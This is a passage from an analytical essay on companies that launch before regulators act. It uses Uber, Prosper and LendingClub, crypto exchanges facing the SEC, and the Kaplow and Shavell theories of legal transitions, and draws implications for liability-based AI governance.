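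In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2025) tested whether mobilising users helped ride-hailing companies win legalisation. They followed all 50 US states from 2012 to 2019 and recorded when companies urged users to sign petitions to state governments. These petitions were associated with a more than fourfold increase in the chance of legalisation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a state's lobbyists employed by ride-hailing companies was associated with an almost 50 per cent higher chance of legalisation.

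But petitions were also associated with stricter rules. Wen and colleagues counted how many of four safety requirements each state imposed: higher insurance than the industry had agreed to, fingerprint checks, commercial licences and annual vehicle inspections. States where companies had mobilised users scored over 75 per cent higher than similar states, while the same increase in lobbying was associated with a score about 20 per cent lower. The petitions' effect on strictness appeared only where users could write their own messages to lawmakers, so some users probably asked for protections that Uber opposed. Uber's petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, but it kept hiring lobbyists.

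These results don't prove that petitions caused the laws, because Uber may have called on its users mainly where it was already in a difficult fight. To correct for this, Wen and colleagues predicted Uber's campaigns from protests by Airbnb hosts, who faced similar fights at the same time. They still make no causal claim, since lawmakers may have treated the two industries alike.

Cities imposed 130 local bans in 64 places between 2009 and 2019. A ban could fail even when voters supported the city. Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for drivers, and in May 2016 its residents voted to keep that rule after Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules. Mobility Lab, a transport research group, includes these events in its account of the companies' lobbying in the states.

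### When the authorities fought back

By contrast, three electric scooter companies that moved first in San Francisco lost the market there. Bird, Lime and Spin put scooters on the city's pavements without permission in 2018. The city ordered the scooters off the streets that June and invited applications for permits. Twelve companies applied, and the two permits reportedly went to Scoot and Skip, neither of which had launched scooters there without permission.

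Scooters were easier to control than ride-hailing because city workers could pick them up from the pavement, whereas an unlicensed taxi looked like any other private car. The city also kept the power to regulate scooters, while California's state government had taken over the regulation of ride-hailing. And losing a permit costs a company far more than a $20,000 penalty. Still, launching without permission set the early movers back by only about a year. In 2019 the city gave permits to Lime and Spin, and Bird bought Scoot.

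Uber's London licence was in doubt for three years. Transport for London, which licenses private hire firms, refused to renew it in September 2017. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and checked its drivers, and to Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could stop officials from seeing the real app. Uber kept operating while it appealed. In 2018 it accepted that the refusal had been justified, and a court gave it a 15-month licence with conditions. Transport for London refused again in 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again, and in 2020 a court gave it another 18 months. Uber changed how it ran its service under this pressure, but it never lost its London customers.

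Some governments did stop the unlicensed service. Uber failed to get UberPop, the European version of UberX, legalised in the Netherlands, and Paris and Seoul banned unlicensed rides. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that Uber provided a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one. According to *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, a study of 99 cities, online platforms had changed or disrupted local rules in half of all cases by 2019, but cities became more willing to enforce their rules over time. Delay doesn't always favour the company, because regulators can learn from one another too.

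The largest dispute was over drivers' employment status. Uber treated them as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or paid holiday. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021) the UK Supreme Court ruled that its British drivers were "workers", who are entitled to both. Uber set aside $600 million for past claims. It paid $100 million to New Jersey in 2022 over unemployment contributions and agreed in 2024 to pay Massachusetts $148 million. In California, legislators passed a law in 2019 that would have made most drivers employees, but Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure that exempted them. Voters approved it in 2020, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2024.

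The three payments total almost $850 million, while Uber's operating profit in 2024 alone was about $2.8 billion. The payments also came long after Uber started in London in 2012, nearly nine years before the British ruling. If Uber could earn 10 per cent a year on its money, the $600 million was worth only about $254 million at launch. These sums leave out the continuing cost of minimum pay and holidays for British drivers, which may matter more in the long run than the three payments.

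Uber's penalties almost certainly did not outweigh the position it gained. Its accumulated losses had reached nearly $33 billion by the end of 2022, and its investors paid much more for growth than for penalties. But one successful company is a poor guide to the average result. A founder deciding in 2012 whether to launch also had to consider the chance of failing, as Sidecar did, and might have expected harsher courts or less helpful politicians than Uber met.

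The law Uber won wasn't final either. *FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool for drivers to estimate lost wages, lists newer protections in Colorado, Minnesota and Washington state. In 2020, Seattle gave drivers the right to challenge unwarranted removal from an app and claim compensation. These rules make the business more expensive, but the lawmakers behind them accepted that it would exist, which the authorities in 2012 did not.

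### Is it right to break the law in order to change it?

A company may gain by this strategy and still be wrong to use it. Elected governments had decided who could carry passengers for money, and Uber replaced their decision with its own. This also harmed people who never agreed to it, including taxi drivers who had paid for licences. Companies that obeyed the law lost business to those that didn't. Edelman (2015) warns in *Whither Uber* that forgiving such violations invites a race to the bottom, which firms with a culture of ignoring laws are likely to win. Uber's white paper supports the warning about a race to the bottom, because Kalanick's reason for entering the market was that obeying the law had put Uber at a disadvantage.

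Edelman sees the same habits in a later dispute. California's regulator notified Uber in 2016 that a service for unaccompanied teenagers would need further approval, and it issued rules for such services in October 2024. Uber announced that it would withdraw its service instead of complying. In *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, Edelman counts 353 days from when Uber learned of the disagreement to the planned withdrawal, and argues that this was ample time to meet the requirements.

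One defence of breaking the old taxi laws is that they favoured taxi owners over passengers. Barry and Pollman point out that a small group with much to gain from a rule will fight hard for it, while the many people who each lose a little hardly notice. Taxi owners benefited from scarce licences, and passengers faced higher fares and longer waits. New York raised its number of taxi licences only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. If a rule survives because the people it harms are unorganised, breaking it may bring legislators closer to what the public wants. An illegal service can also show legislators how much demand there is. Before Uber, nobody could be sure how many people in San Francisco would use such rides. By 2014 a quarter of the city's residents did so at least once a month.

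The study by Wen and colleagues lends this defence some support, since users who wrote their own messages seem to have told legislators things the companies would have preferred to leave out. But popularity is a poor guide when the harm falls on others. Barry and Pollman imagine a town whose voters relax limits on pollution in a river that flows to other cities. They also doubt that popular support means much when customers don't understand what they are giving up.

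The argument from information also depends on openness, because a firm can't claim to be teaching the authorities if it hides its conduct from them. A protester who breaks a law to change it usually does so in public and accepts the penalty. Uber acted openly when it published its policy in 2013, but its Greyball tool could keep officials from seeing what it was doing, and the company also concealed a data breach in 2016.

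An open experiment can still be limited. A few hundred cars in one city would have shown whether people wanted the service, and the city could easily have stopped them if the results were bad. San Francisco ran its scooter permits as this kind of trial, with a cap on numbers, and learned from it without first giving up control. Where officials refuse every trial because an established industry objects, a company has a better excuse for starting without their approval. That excuse covers a small, visible service but not growing until nobody can stop it, because by then legislators are no longer free to act on what they have learned.

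## The view that enforcement without rules stifles useful products: fintech

The ride-hailing companies mostly dealt with officials who ordered them to stop and then did nothing. Financial technology (fintech) companies in the United States have faced a more forceful regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can sue over a product for which it has never written a rule, and *Chenery* left it wide freedom to make policy that way. The industry complains that the lawsuits come before the rules, and that this keeps useful products from reaching the public.

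### The complaint and the reply

Suppose a company has designed a digital token that people can trade online. US law requires anyone who sells a "security", such as a share or a bond, to register it with the SEC and publish detailed information about it, unless an exemption applies. The company's lawyers can't tell whether the token is a security. If they ask the SEC, the answer may take years, or asking may prompt an investigation. A careful company drops the product or launches it abroad, and investors' money goes with it. A bolder company launches anyway. When the SEC eventually sues the bolder company, the ruling shapes the law for the careful ones too, although they had no say in the case. If the SEC wrote a rule instead, it would normally have to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone.

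Some people who want more AI regulation and some who want less share parts of this complaint. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, wants stronger regulation of AI, partly because "uncertain liability creates paralysis". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants governments to hold off on new AI rules and rely on general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. But it also wants agencies to publish guidance on how those laws apply to AI, so that companies can find out in advance what they mean.

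Asking regulators for permission first can be slow. In ICLE's example, General Motors petitioned the US road safety regulator in January 2018 for exemptions that would allow a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to seek public comment, and General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020, before the regulator had made a decision. ICLE prefers the approach Congress took to space tourism in 2004. Congress barred safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, but operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and remained liable for accidents. ICLE credits this law with helping to create a thriving space industry, though satellite launches and government contracts probably did more for that industry than tourism did.

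The agencies reply that the law already exists. Congress defined "security" broadly so that sellers could not escape the law by inventing a new kind of investment, and a regulator that had to write a rule for each invention would always be years behind. When the SEC rejected a petition for rules on crypto-assets in December 2023, its chair, Gary Gensler, gave as his first reason that existing laws already applied.

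Agencies also suspect that companies ask for clarity when they want exemption. A company told plainly that its token is a security has a clear answer, yet it often keeps asking for a different one. Surveys can't show whether the agencies are right, because a company that wanted an exemption would also tell a pollster that it wanted clear law. Comparing what happened to companies that took different risks under the same regulator is more useful.

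### LendingClub stops and Prosper carries on

Prosper and LendingClub ran websites where people lent small sums to strangers. Someone might ask for $10,000 to pay off a credit card, and dozens of lenders would each put in $25 or more. Prosper made its first loans in November 2005 and LendingClub in June 2007. Neither registered with the SEC. Both thought their business was similar to a bank's and that bank regulators should oversee them, according to Future Nexus' *A Look Back at the Lending Club and Prosper Quiet Periods* (2011).

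On 7 April 2008 LendingClub stopped taking lenders' money and prepared to register the notes it sold them, but it kept making loans from its own funds. Prosper disagreed that the law required registration and carried on. GAO's *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that Prosper had filed with the SEC in October 2007 to register a market where lenders could resell their notes, but not the notes themselves.

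LendingClub reopened to lenders on 13 October 2008. Prosper closed to both lenders and borrowers within three days. The SEC issued a cease-and-desist order against Prosper on 24 November, more than five weeks after it closed.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2008) applied two Supreme Court tests, both much older than online lending, to the notes Prosper sold. Under *Howey*, a 1946 case about plots in a Florida orange grove, people hold a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Prosper had advertised better returns than shares or savings accounts. It collected all the repayments, and lenders could not learn a borrower's name. Under *Reves*, a 1990 case, a promissory note counts as a security unless it closely resembles one of several listed exceptions. Those exceptions include notes from consumer financing,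 and most of Prosper's loans were to consumers, so it had an argument. The SEC answered that Prosper sold the notes to the general public as investments, and that no other regulator protected the buyers from false statements.

This was the first application of an old standard to a new practice. The result was fairly predictable, and LendingClub had predicted it six months earlier. The table shows each company's new loans, calculated from GAO's published running totals.

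| Period | Prosper ($ million) | LendingClub ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2008: both open | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| April–September 2008: LendingClub closed to lenders | 46.1 | 4.6 |
| October 2008–June 2009: Prosper closed from mid-October | 3.0 | 23.6 |
| July 2009–December 2010: both open | 35.8 | 159.9 |
| January–March 2011: both open | 11.5 | 46.0 |

LendingClub's pause lasted 189 days and Prosper's 270. By March 2011 LendingClub had lent $249 million and Prosper $226 million, although LendingClub had started 19 months later. Prosper reported in its *Form 10-K* for 2013 that it had lent about $801 million since 2006, while LendingClub reported more than $6 billion in the prospectus for its stock market listing the following year. By April 2026 LendingClub was a nationally chartered bank that had made more than $100 billion of loans (LendingClub 2026).

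Prosper's decision also cost it money. The SEC's order carried no fine, but NASAA (2008), the association of state securities regulators, announced a $1 million settlement a week later. Renton (2013), in *Class Action Lawsuit Against Prosper Has Been Settled*, reports that Prosper agreed to pay $10 million over three years to settle a class action brought by lenders. According to the SEC, Prosper had arranged about $174 million of loans and charged borrowers fees of 1 to 3 per cent, or roughly $1.7 million to $5.2 million in total. The two settlements therefore cost at least twice what it had earned from those fees.

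The pause also stopped Prosper's growth while its losses stayed about the same. Prosper's *Form 10-Q* (2009) records that its cash fell from $9.8 million to $2.1 million in the first nine months of 2009, and the company warned that it might not survive without new funding. It had lost slightly more in the same months of 2008, when it was open. While it was closed, it spent about $2 million less on marketing but almost $1 million more on professional services.

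### Did waiting pay?

LendingClub did well after its pause, but other causes probably helped. Finovate's *Lending Club Abruptly Shuts Down Peer Lending*, a report from the time, noted that the company had already been gaining quickly on Prosper. The two companies' loans also differed. Prosper had accepted borrowers with credit scores below 600 and raised the minimum to 640 after its own pause. Lenders who had lost money on the earlier loans might have left Prosper regardless of what the SEC did.

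LendingClub was also lucky to reopen during the financial crisis, when banks were cutting back on consumer credit. And it had enough money to wait, whereas a poorer start-up would have had to close completely. LendingClub's *Form 10-K* (2010) shows that by March 2010 the company had funded almost $20 million of its $100 million in loans itself, which kept borrowers coming during the pause.

LendingClub also launched without seeking permission. It sold unregistered notes for ten months and stopped when the legal risk became obvious. Its history therefore supports launching and then stopping early rather than staying out until the law is settled.

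Even so, the SEC's action against Prosper clearly mattered. During LendingClub's pause, Prosper lent ten times as much as LendingClub. If the SEC had taken another four years to act, Prosper could have fixed its lending standards and signed up the customers who later went to LendingClub. Instead, Prosper closed the same week LendingClub reopened, and LendingClub had little competition for nine months. By contrast, regulators let Lyft continue, so Uber gave up waiting.

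### What registration did to the product

The critics' strongest evidence from this episode concerns the product rather than the companies. Verstein (2011), in *The Misregulation of Person-to-Person Lending*, argues that the SEC misunderstood the business and made it riskier, more expensive and less competitive.

The SEC's intervention gave Prosper's lenders better information, but it also exposed them to the platform's failure. Before registration, a lender received a note that represented a share of a particular borrower's loan. Afterwards, Prosper kept the loan and sold the lender a note of its own, which it had to repay only if the borrower repaid. If Prosper went bankrupt, the lender's rights would be uncertain, and in 2009 bankruptcy was a real possibility.

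The filings were also of limited use to lenders. Both companies had to file details of every loan with the SEC, although SEC staff agreed that lenders were unlikely to read the filings when the same details were on the website. GAO found that some borrowers had revealed enough about themselves that a reader might identify them from these public documents. The SEC argued that the filings created a permanent record and let investors sue over false statements, which is a real benefit for someone who has lost money.

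State regulators added their own conditions. In Texas the companies failed a test of whether an issuer earns enough to repay its debts, even though they owed lenders nothing when a borrower defaulted. In April 2011 lenders in 20 states still couldn't use either site. Future Nexus put the legal cost of registering at more than $1 million and concluded that this cost had left the market to the two existing companies. LendingClub therefore benefited from its caution partly because the cost of registering kept out new competitors.

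Verstein feared for the industry's existence, but it later grew, so he was too pessimistic about the companies. He was closer to right about ordinary people lending to each other. Of the $6 billion in loans reported in LendingClub's prospectus, only $1.8 billion came through the registered notes. The rest came through a trust and through sales of whole loans, which mostly suited larger investors. LendingClub stopped selling notes to the public in 2020. Registration was probably not the only reason, since large investors are cheaper to serve, but the business prospered partly by moving away from the product that the SEC had regulated.

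### Crypto: the regulator changes its mind

The SEC's cases against cryptocurrency companies lasted much longer, and most of them ended very differently. In December 2020 it sued Ripple Labs over $1.3 billion in sales of a token called XRP, which the company had been selling since 2013. Within weeks Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, suspended trading in XRP, and it did not resume for two and a half years. This is a good example for critics of regulation by enforcement, because a lawsuit against one company changed the conduct of another that the SEC had not sued.

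The litigation did little to clarify the law. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law by selling XRP directly to institutions, but not by selling it on exchanges, where buyers couldn't know whose tokens they were buying. Less than three weeks later, in a case against Terraform Labs, another judge on the same court rejected that distinction. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in 2024, after the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. In 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, and Ripple asked her to reduce the fine to $50 million. She refused, both sides dropped their appeals in August, and the original fine stood.

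In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules, asking which tokens are securities and how a company could register them. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange and rejected the petition that December. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the SEC's case proceed because she thought the transactions fitted comfortably within a framework that courts had used for nearly eighty years. In January 2025, however, an appeals court held that the SEC had not properly explained why it refused to write rules, though it didn't order the agency to write any.

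Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month, and in February the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, which paid no penalty. It dropped cases against two other exchanges, Kraken and Binance, over the following months. The companies had helped bring about this change. Coinbase and Ripple were among the biggest donors to Fairshake, a political committee that, with its affiliates, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. The crypto companies relied more on money than Uber, which had recruited its passengers to change the law.

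### Who gained?

The clearest comparison concerns staking, in which customers commit their tokens to help run a blockchain and earn rewards. The SEC objected to the staking services of both Kraken and Coinbase. Kraken settled in February 2023, paying $30 million and closing the service to American customers. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, dissented because the agency had never told companies how to register such a service. Coinbase fought the SEC and kept its service running in most states. In 2024 it took in about $700 million from staking, most of which it passed on to customers. Kraken did not reopen its American service until January 2025, so settling left it without American staking customers or the revenue from them for almost two years, while Coinbase continued to earn both.

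Deciding to leave the market did not protect Bittrex, a smaller exchange, from enforcement either. It announced in March 2023 that it would withdraw from the United States. The SEC sued it less than three weeks later, and its American business filed for bankruptcy in May.

Fighting the SEC was less profitable when the agency acted early. Telegram, the messaging company, had raised $1.7 billion for a planned token when the SEC obtained an emergency court order in October 2019, just before the launch. A judge sided with the SEC the following March. Telegram abandoned the project, returned more than $1.2 billion to investors and paid an $18.5 million penalty. Its messaging app was already popular, but the unlaunched token had no users who might have campaigned to keep it and no revenue to pay for years of appeals.

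The SEC may also have been right to prevent at least one product. In 2021 Coinbase told the agency about Lend, a planned account that would pay interest on customers' tokens. The SEC threatened to sue, and Coinbase cancelled the launch, complaining that the agency hadn't explained its objection. BlockFi had offered similar accounts without registering. It agreed to pay $100 million to federal and state regulators in February 2022 and went bankrupt in November, leaving customers unable to withdraw their money. Coinbase's product might have been safer, but cancelling it spared customers the risk that it wasn't. The number of products that enforcement prevents is therefore a poor measure of how much it harms the public.

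Companies that defied regulators did best where the law was doubtful. The laws against money laundering were much clearer, and in 2023 Binance agreed to pay the US government $4.3 billion for violations that included breaches of them. It did not get that money back when the SEC dropped its own case in 2025.

Given these outcomes, the probability of a penalty in the expected penalty formula has to include the chance that the agency still wants to win when the case ends. The Ripple case lasted more than four and a half years, longer than a presidential term. A company with enough money can try to prolong a case until the next election, and it can spend some of the money on the election. A company that settles early gives up the chance that the agency will lose interest in winning.

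### Relief without rules

Congress has enacted only some of the legislation the industry wanted. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. That month the House also passed the Clarity Act, a broader bill that would divide responsibility for crypto-assets between the SEC and the commodities regulator. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the bill as the first US regulatory framework for the whole sector.

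The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, voting 49 to 50 on a motion to take it up. Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed the bill, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported on 22 October that it was still awaiting action.

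According to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026), the crypto industry had spent years "begging Washington for clear rules". By late 2026 it had escaped most of the lawsuits without getting most of the rules. If companies only wanted exemption, as the agencies suspect, they could have stopped lobbying once the SEC dropped its cases, but they kept pressing for the bill. A friendly statute would give them both leniency and certainty, so their persistence doesn't show which they value more. They do have reason to want that leniency in writing, since a future SEC could sue again over new conduct.

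### Supervised trials

Governments have tried to give companies an alternative to defying regulators or delaying products. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches and advises. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016. In its first two rounds it received 146 applications, accepted 50 and saw 41 companies start tests. More than fifty countries have since set up similar schemes.

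The main study of the British scheme is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020). It compared the money fintech companies raised before and after entering the sandbox with the money raised by companies that did not enter. Because companies joined in successive rounds, a single boom in fintech investment could not explain the whole result. After entry, companies raised about 15 per cent more capital than the comparison group, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. The authors think admission reduced investors' doubts about both the company and its legal position.

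The comparison can't fully remove selection. The regulator chose companies with innovative products that were ready for testing, and investors look for much the same qualities. A company may also apply just as it prepares to raise money, so its funding would have risen anyway. Because companies joined in rounds, the comparison can better account for trends that affect every company, but not for selection. Some of the extra money may also have been diverted from companies that weren't admitted, if investors treated admission as an official endorsement. And fundraising is only an indirect measure of what matters, which is whether customers got useful products they would otherwise have missed.

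In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, gave a "no-action letter" to Upstart, an American lender that uses AI. The Bureau promised not to take action over specified aspects of Upstart's automated credit decisions. In 2022 Upstart asked to end a renewed version of the arrangement because it wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the Bureau's approval. A promise about one version of a product soon loses its value if the company changes the product every few months, as AI developers do.

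Peirce proposed a broader promise in 2020. New token projects would have been exempt from registration for three years if they published specified information and remained liable for fraud. Any company that met these conditions could have used the safe harbour without having to be selected. The SEC never adopted the proposal.

Such schemes are hard to sustain when companies outside them can launch freely. A company in a sandbox accepts a limit on its customers, which is a serious handicap if an unrestricted rival takes the rest of the market. LendingClub could withstand six months without lenders' money because the SEC then stopped Prosper for nine. Kraken gave up its staking service, while Coinbase kept its own long enough for the SEC to change its mind. The two cases differed in how quickly the SEC dealt with the rival and whether it stood by its decision.

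## The view that judgment after the fact disciplines firms that expect it

Coinbase and Kraken both had to guess whether the SEC would stand by its view of the law. Critics of regulation by enforcement think companies shouldn't have to guess. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, thinks the guessing is useful, because a company that will bear the cost of a later rule has a reason to work out what the rule will be and build for it. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued, against the conventional view at the time, that governments usually should not protect people from the cost of legal change.

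### Kaplow's argument

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, treats a change in the law as a risk like any other and compares it to a flood. People who own land by a river build less on it if they will bear the flood damage themselves. If the government pays for the damage, they build too much, because they keep the profits and pass on the losses. In the same way, a company that stands to lose its investment when the government bans a product will invest less in products that are likely to be banned, which is desirable if those products are harmful.

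Governments can soften a new rule by compensating companies, delaying the rule or exempting existing products (grandfathering). Kaplow objects to all three because a company that expects relief ignores the part of the loss that the government will cover. He thinks compensation does less damage than exemption because the harmful product at least comes off the market.

Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a companion chatbot that it expects to sell for ten years. Design A keeps users talking for as long as possible and earns $10 million a year. Design B cuts off very long conversations and earns $8 million. Design A has a 70 per cent chance of harming its users. The harm would cost them $15 million a year, and the government would eventually ban the design. To keep the sums simple, ignore interest and assume the company can't switch designs later.

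| What the company expects if design A is harmful | Expected profit from A ($ million) | Profit from B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A ban after four years | 58 | 80 |
| A ban after four years that exempts existing products | 100 | 80 |
| A ban after eight years | 86 | 80 |
| A ban after eight years, plus payment for past harm | 2 | 80 |

With a ban after four years, design A earns $40 million for certain and has a 30 per cent chance of earning another $60 million, so the company chooses B. Either an exemption for existing products or a promise to cover just over half of the lost profit would lead it to choose A.

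A slow government also makes design A the better choice for the company. Kaplow proposes applying the rule retroactively, so that if the product was harmful all along, the company also pays for the harm it did before the government found out. This works even if the company only estimates a 70 per cent chance that design A is harmful, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to investigate. Kaplow makes an exception for harm that arises only because circumstances change. If a device interferes with a technology that somebody invents later, it did no harm before the invention, and charging the company for those years would discourage a harmless product.

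The argument also applies to rewards. If the government subsidises some kind of research only for newcomers, it penalises the people who saw the need early. By this logic, a legislature that rewards labs for adopting a safety test should also reward the labs that already used it.

### Can firms forecast the rule, and will it be right?

A company can prepare for a later rule only if it has some idea what the rule will be. In 2008 LendingClub predicted the rule correctly and Prosper did not. Kaplow concedes that people misjudge risks, and that many underestimate the risk of floods, but he expects companies to do better than individuals. Where they don't, he prefers compulsory insurance to government relief, because the premium reflects the risk even if the buyer doesn't believe in it.

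Calfee and Craswell showed that wide uncertainty about the standard can lead even a well-informed firm to take too little care, so the discipline Kaplow describes should be weakest in a technology's first years.

What the later rule will depend on also matters. If it depends on harm, a company can forecast it by studying its own product, which it is better placed to do than anyone else. But the company would do better to study voters if the rule depends on the next election. The crypto companies that fought the SEC until 2025 benefited from a political forecast that gave them no reason to make their products safer.

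The later rule also has to be a good one, because the fear of mistaken bans discourages useful products. Kaplow replies that a government which is right more often than not will still do good on average, and that even a mistaken ban makes specialised equipment worthless, so it is better if firms have built less of it. Governments can't solve the problem by giving relief only when a reform is bad, because officials who could recognise a bad reform could drop it. That seems correct, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments are usually right, and Kaplow admits that he hasn't studied government behaviour in depth. The assumption is probably weakest for new technologies, which regulators understand least.

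### Will the government keep its resolve?

Kaplow mostly assumes that a government announces its policy on relief and sticks to it, though he knows this is difficult. Once people have built on a flood plain and lost their homes, refusing to help them seems cruel and can't undo their decision to build there. But if a government keeps helping people after promising not to, eventually nobody will believe the promise. He suggests that constitutional limits or strong norms might hold a government to its word, and leaves the details to others.

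In the chatbot example, a company that faces a ban after four years will choose design A if it puts the chance of an exemption above 52 per cent. It can raise that chance by signing up more users. Kaplow's reasoning therefore explains Uber's conduct as well as LendingClub's. Both companies acted on the law they expected, and Uber correctly expected the law to change in its favour. Each time a government legalises a violation because it has become popular, the next company has more reason to expect the same.

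Relief can also make good reforms possible. Taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences will fight deregulation less if the government compensates them. Kaplow answers that governments tend to compensate whoever has influence, whether or not the reform is good. And companies that expect compensation for losing a privilege have more reason to lobby for the privilege.

### Can the firm pay?

In the last row of the table, the company owes $120 million if design A proves harmful. If it has paid its profits out to its owners and has less than about $8.6 million left, it will choose design A anyway, because it can't lose money it doesn't have. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. Such firms take too little care and do too many risky things. Governments can require minimum assets, make a parent company or another party with some control liable as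 well, or regulate safety directly. Whether the largest AI companies are judgment-proof depends on how much harm they might do.

### When an exemption makes sense

Steven Shavell, Kaplow's Harvard colleague and frequent coauthor, thinks governments should sometimes exempt companies that complied with the old law. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2007), he imagines a factory that installed the required smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should install it, but the old factory would have to pay the full price just to remove the extra pollution that its current scrubber misses.

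In his example, a firm's safety device leaves a 7 per cent risk of an accident that would cost $700,000, so the expected harm is $49,000. A better precaution costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5 per cent, for a total cost of $55,000. The firm should keep its old device, even though a newcomer should take the better precaution. If instead the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 precaution would cut the risk to 4 per cent, the old device costs society $63,000 and the new precaution $58,000, so the firm should switch.

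This argument covers only precautions that last. A company can change its schedule for inspecting a tank for leaks at any time, so a new inspection rule should apply to everyone at once. For an AI lab, retraining a model is like replacing a scrubber, and watching for misuse is like inspecting the tank. A legislature that followed Shavell might exempt existing models from a new rule on training data but not from a new rule on monitoring. It would also put a time limit on the exemption. Shavell criticises the US Clean Air Act for potentially exempting old power plants forever, even though old plants become more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improve. AI safety methods change much faster than scrubbers, so exemptions for AI models should presumably be short.

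Shavell thinks Kaplow and others missed a distinction between strict liability and legal standards. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell agrees with Kaplow that nobody should be exempt from that, because a firm that pays for its pollution will replace its scrubber when doing so is worthwhile. Under a legal standard, a firm only has to take the required precautions. Shavell argues that an exemption does not harm incentives in this case, because the regulator chose the old scrubber and the firm's expectations could not have affected that choice.

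That works for factories but fits a new technology badly. If no rule tells an AI developer how to build its product, the developer does have a choice, and Kaplow's analysis applies better. Shavell would sometimes exempt firms even where no earlier rule existed, if changing an existing plant costs much more than building a new one correctly. A developer that expected this exemption would have less reason to build something easy to change. Neither Kaplow nor Shavell would exempt design A, which does more harm each year than it earns.

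Shavell also disputes the complaint that fear of stricter rules keeps useful products off the market. Firms that meet a standard don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they tend to do too much of a risky activity, and some discouragement brings them closer to the right amount. He makes an exception for standards that a government tightens without good reason. His reply is less convincing for products that largely benefit people who don't pay for them, since companies may already supply too little of those.

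### The fairness objection

Even if retroactive judgment gives companies good incentives, it may be unfair. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court based its presumption against retroactive statutes on fairness, because people should have "an opportunity to know what the law is" and to act accordingly. Showing that a penalty would have influenced a company that expected it doesn't make the penalty fair to a company that didn't.

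Kaplow thinks arguments from expectations are circular. People can reasonably expect relief when laws change only if governments normally give it, so their expectations can't settle whether governments should. Everyone also knows that laws change. Someone who goes to medical school bets on future tax rates, malpractice law and public spending on health, and few people think the government should compensate doctors when those change.

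Adler, in *Legal Transitions* (2003), considers an objection that is harder for economists to dismiss. If people dislike seeing anyone treated in a way they think unfair, retroactive penalties make them worse off, and a theory that aims at people's well-being must count that against the penalties. Kaplow accepts that such feelings could matter if they were strong enough. Adler points out that the objection succeeds only if well-being means getting what one prefers, as most economists believe. On the rival view, only what objectively improves a person's life counts. Adler also doubts that anyone can always compare fines on some people with injuries that others avoid.

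A more direct reply is that a company exploiting a known grey area isn't surprised by later enforcement. Uber published a policy on how long it would wait for regulators to act before copying its rivals. A lab whose lawyers have estimated the odds of losing a copyright case knows about the risk. European judges reason similarly when they expect professionals to seek legal advice.

This reply justifies making such a company pay for the harm it did, but it is a weaker defence of punishment beyond that. A company can know that its conduct is risky without being able to find out what would be safe, and its only opportunity to conform is then to stay out of the business. Kaplow also accepts that rulers can use retroactive penalties to single out opponents, and that banning such penalties can help prevent this. Fairness therefore seems to favour compensating victims over imposing large fines when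 the law was truly unclear, and heavier penalties when a company hid what it was doing.

### Liability in place of detailed rules for AI

Some scholars want to regulate AI mainly through liability. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act, which set detailed requirements in advance. The draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They objected that a developer can't check data for errors without knowing the truth it is supposed to reflect, and that even accurate data goes out of date. They were also sceptical of human oversight, because AI systems produce too many outputs for people to review and the worst ones may be rare. The final Act asks for error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible".

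Kretschmer and colleagues propose making companies liable when a breach of the law occurs. A company would then need to know what data it had used and how to retrain the system to fix the problem. They would divide liability between developers and the businesses that deploy AI according to the source of the harm. Their proposal relies on Kaplow's idea that a company will prepare for a judgment it expects.

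Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to extend liability to catastrophes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he starts from the judgment-proof problem. A lawsuit can make a company pay for a modest harm, but a catastrophe would bankrupt the company or even destroy the legal system. Weil wrote in Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about still greater harm.

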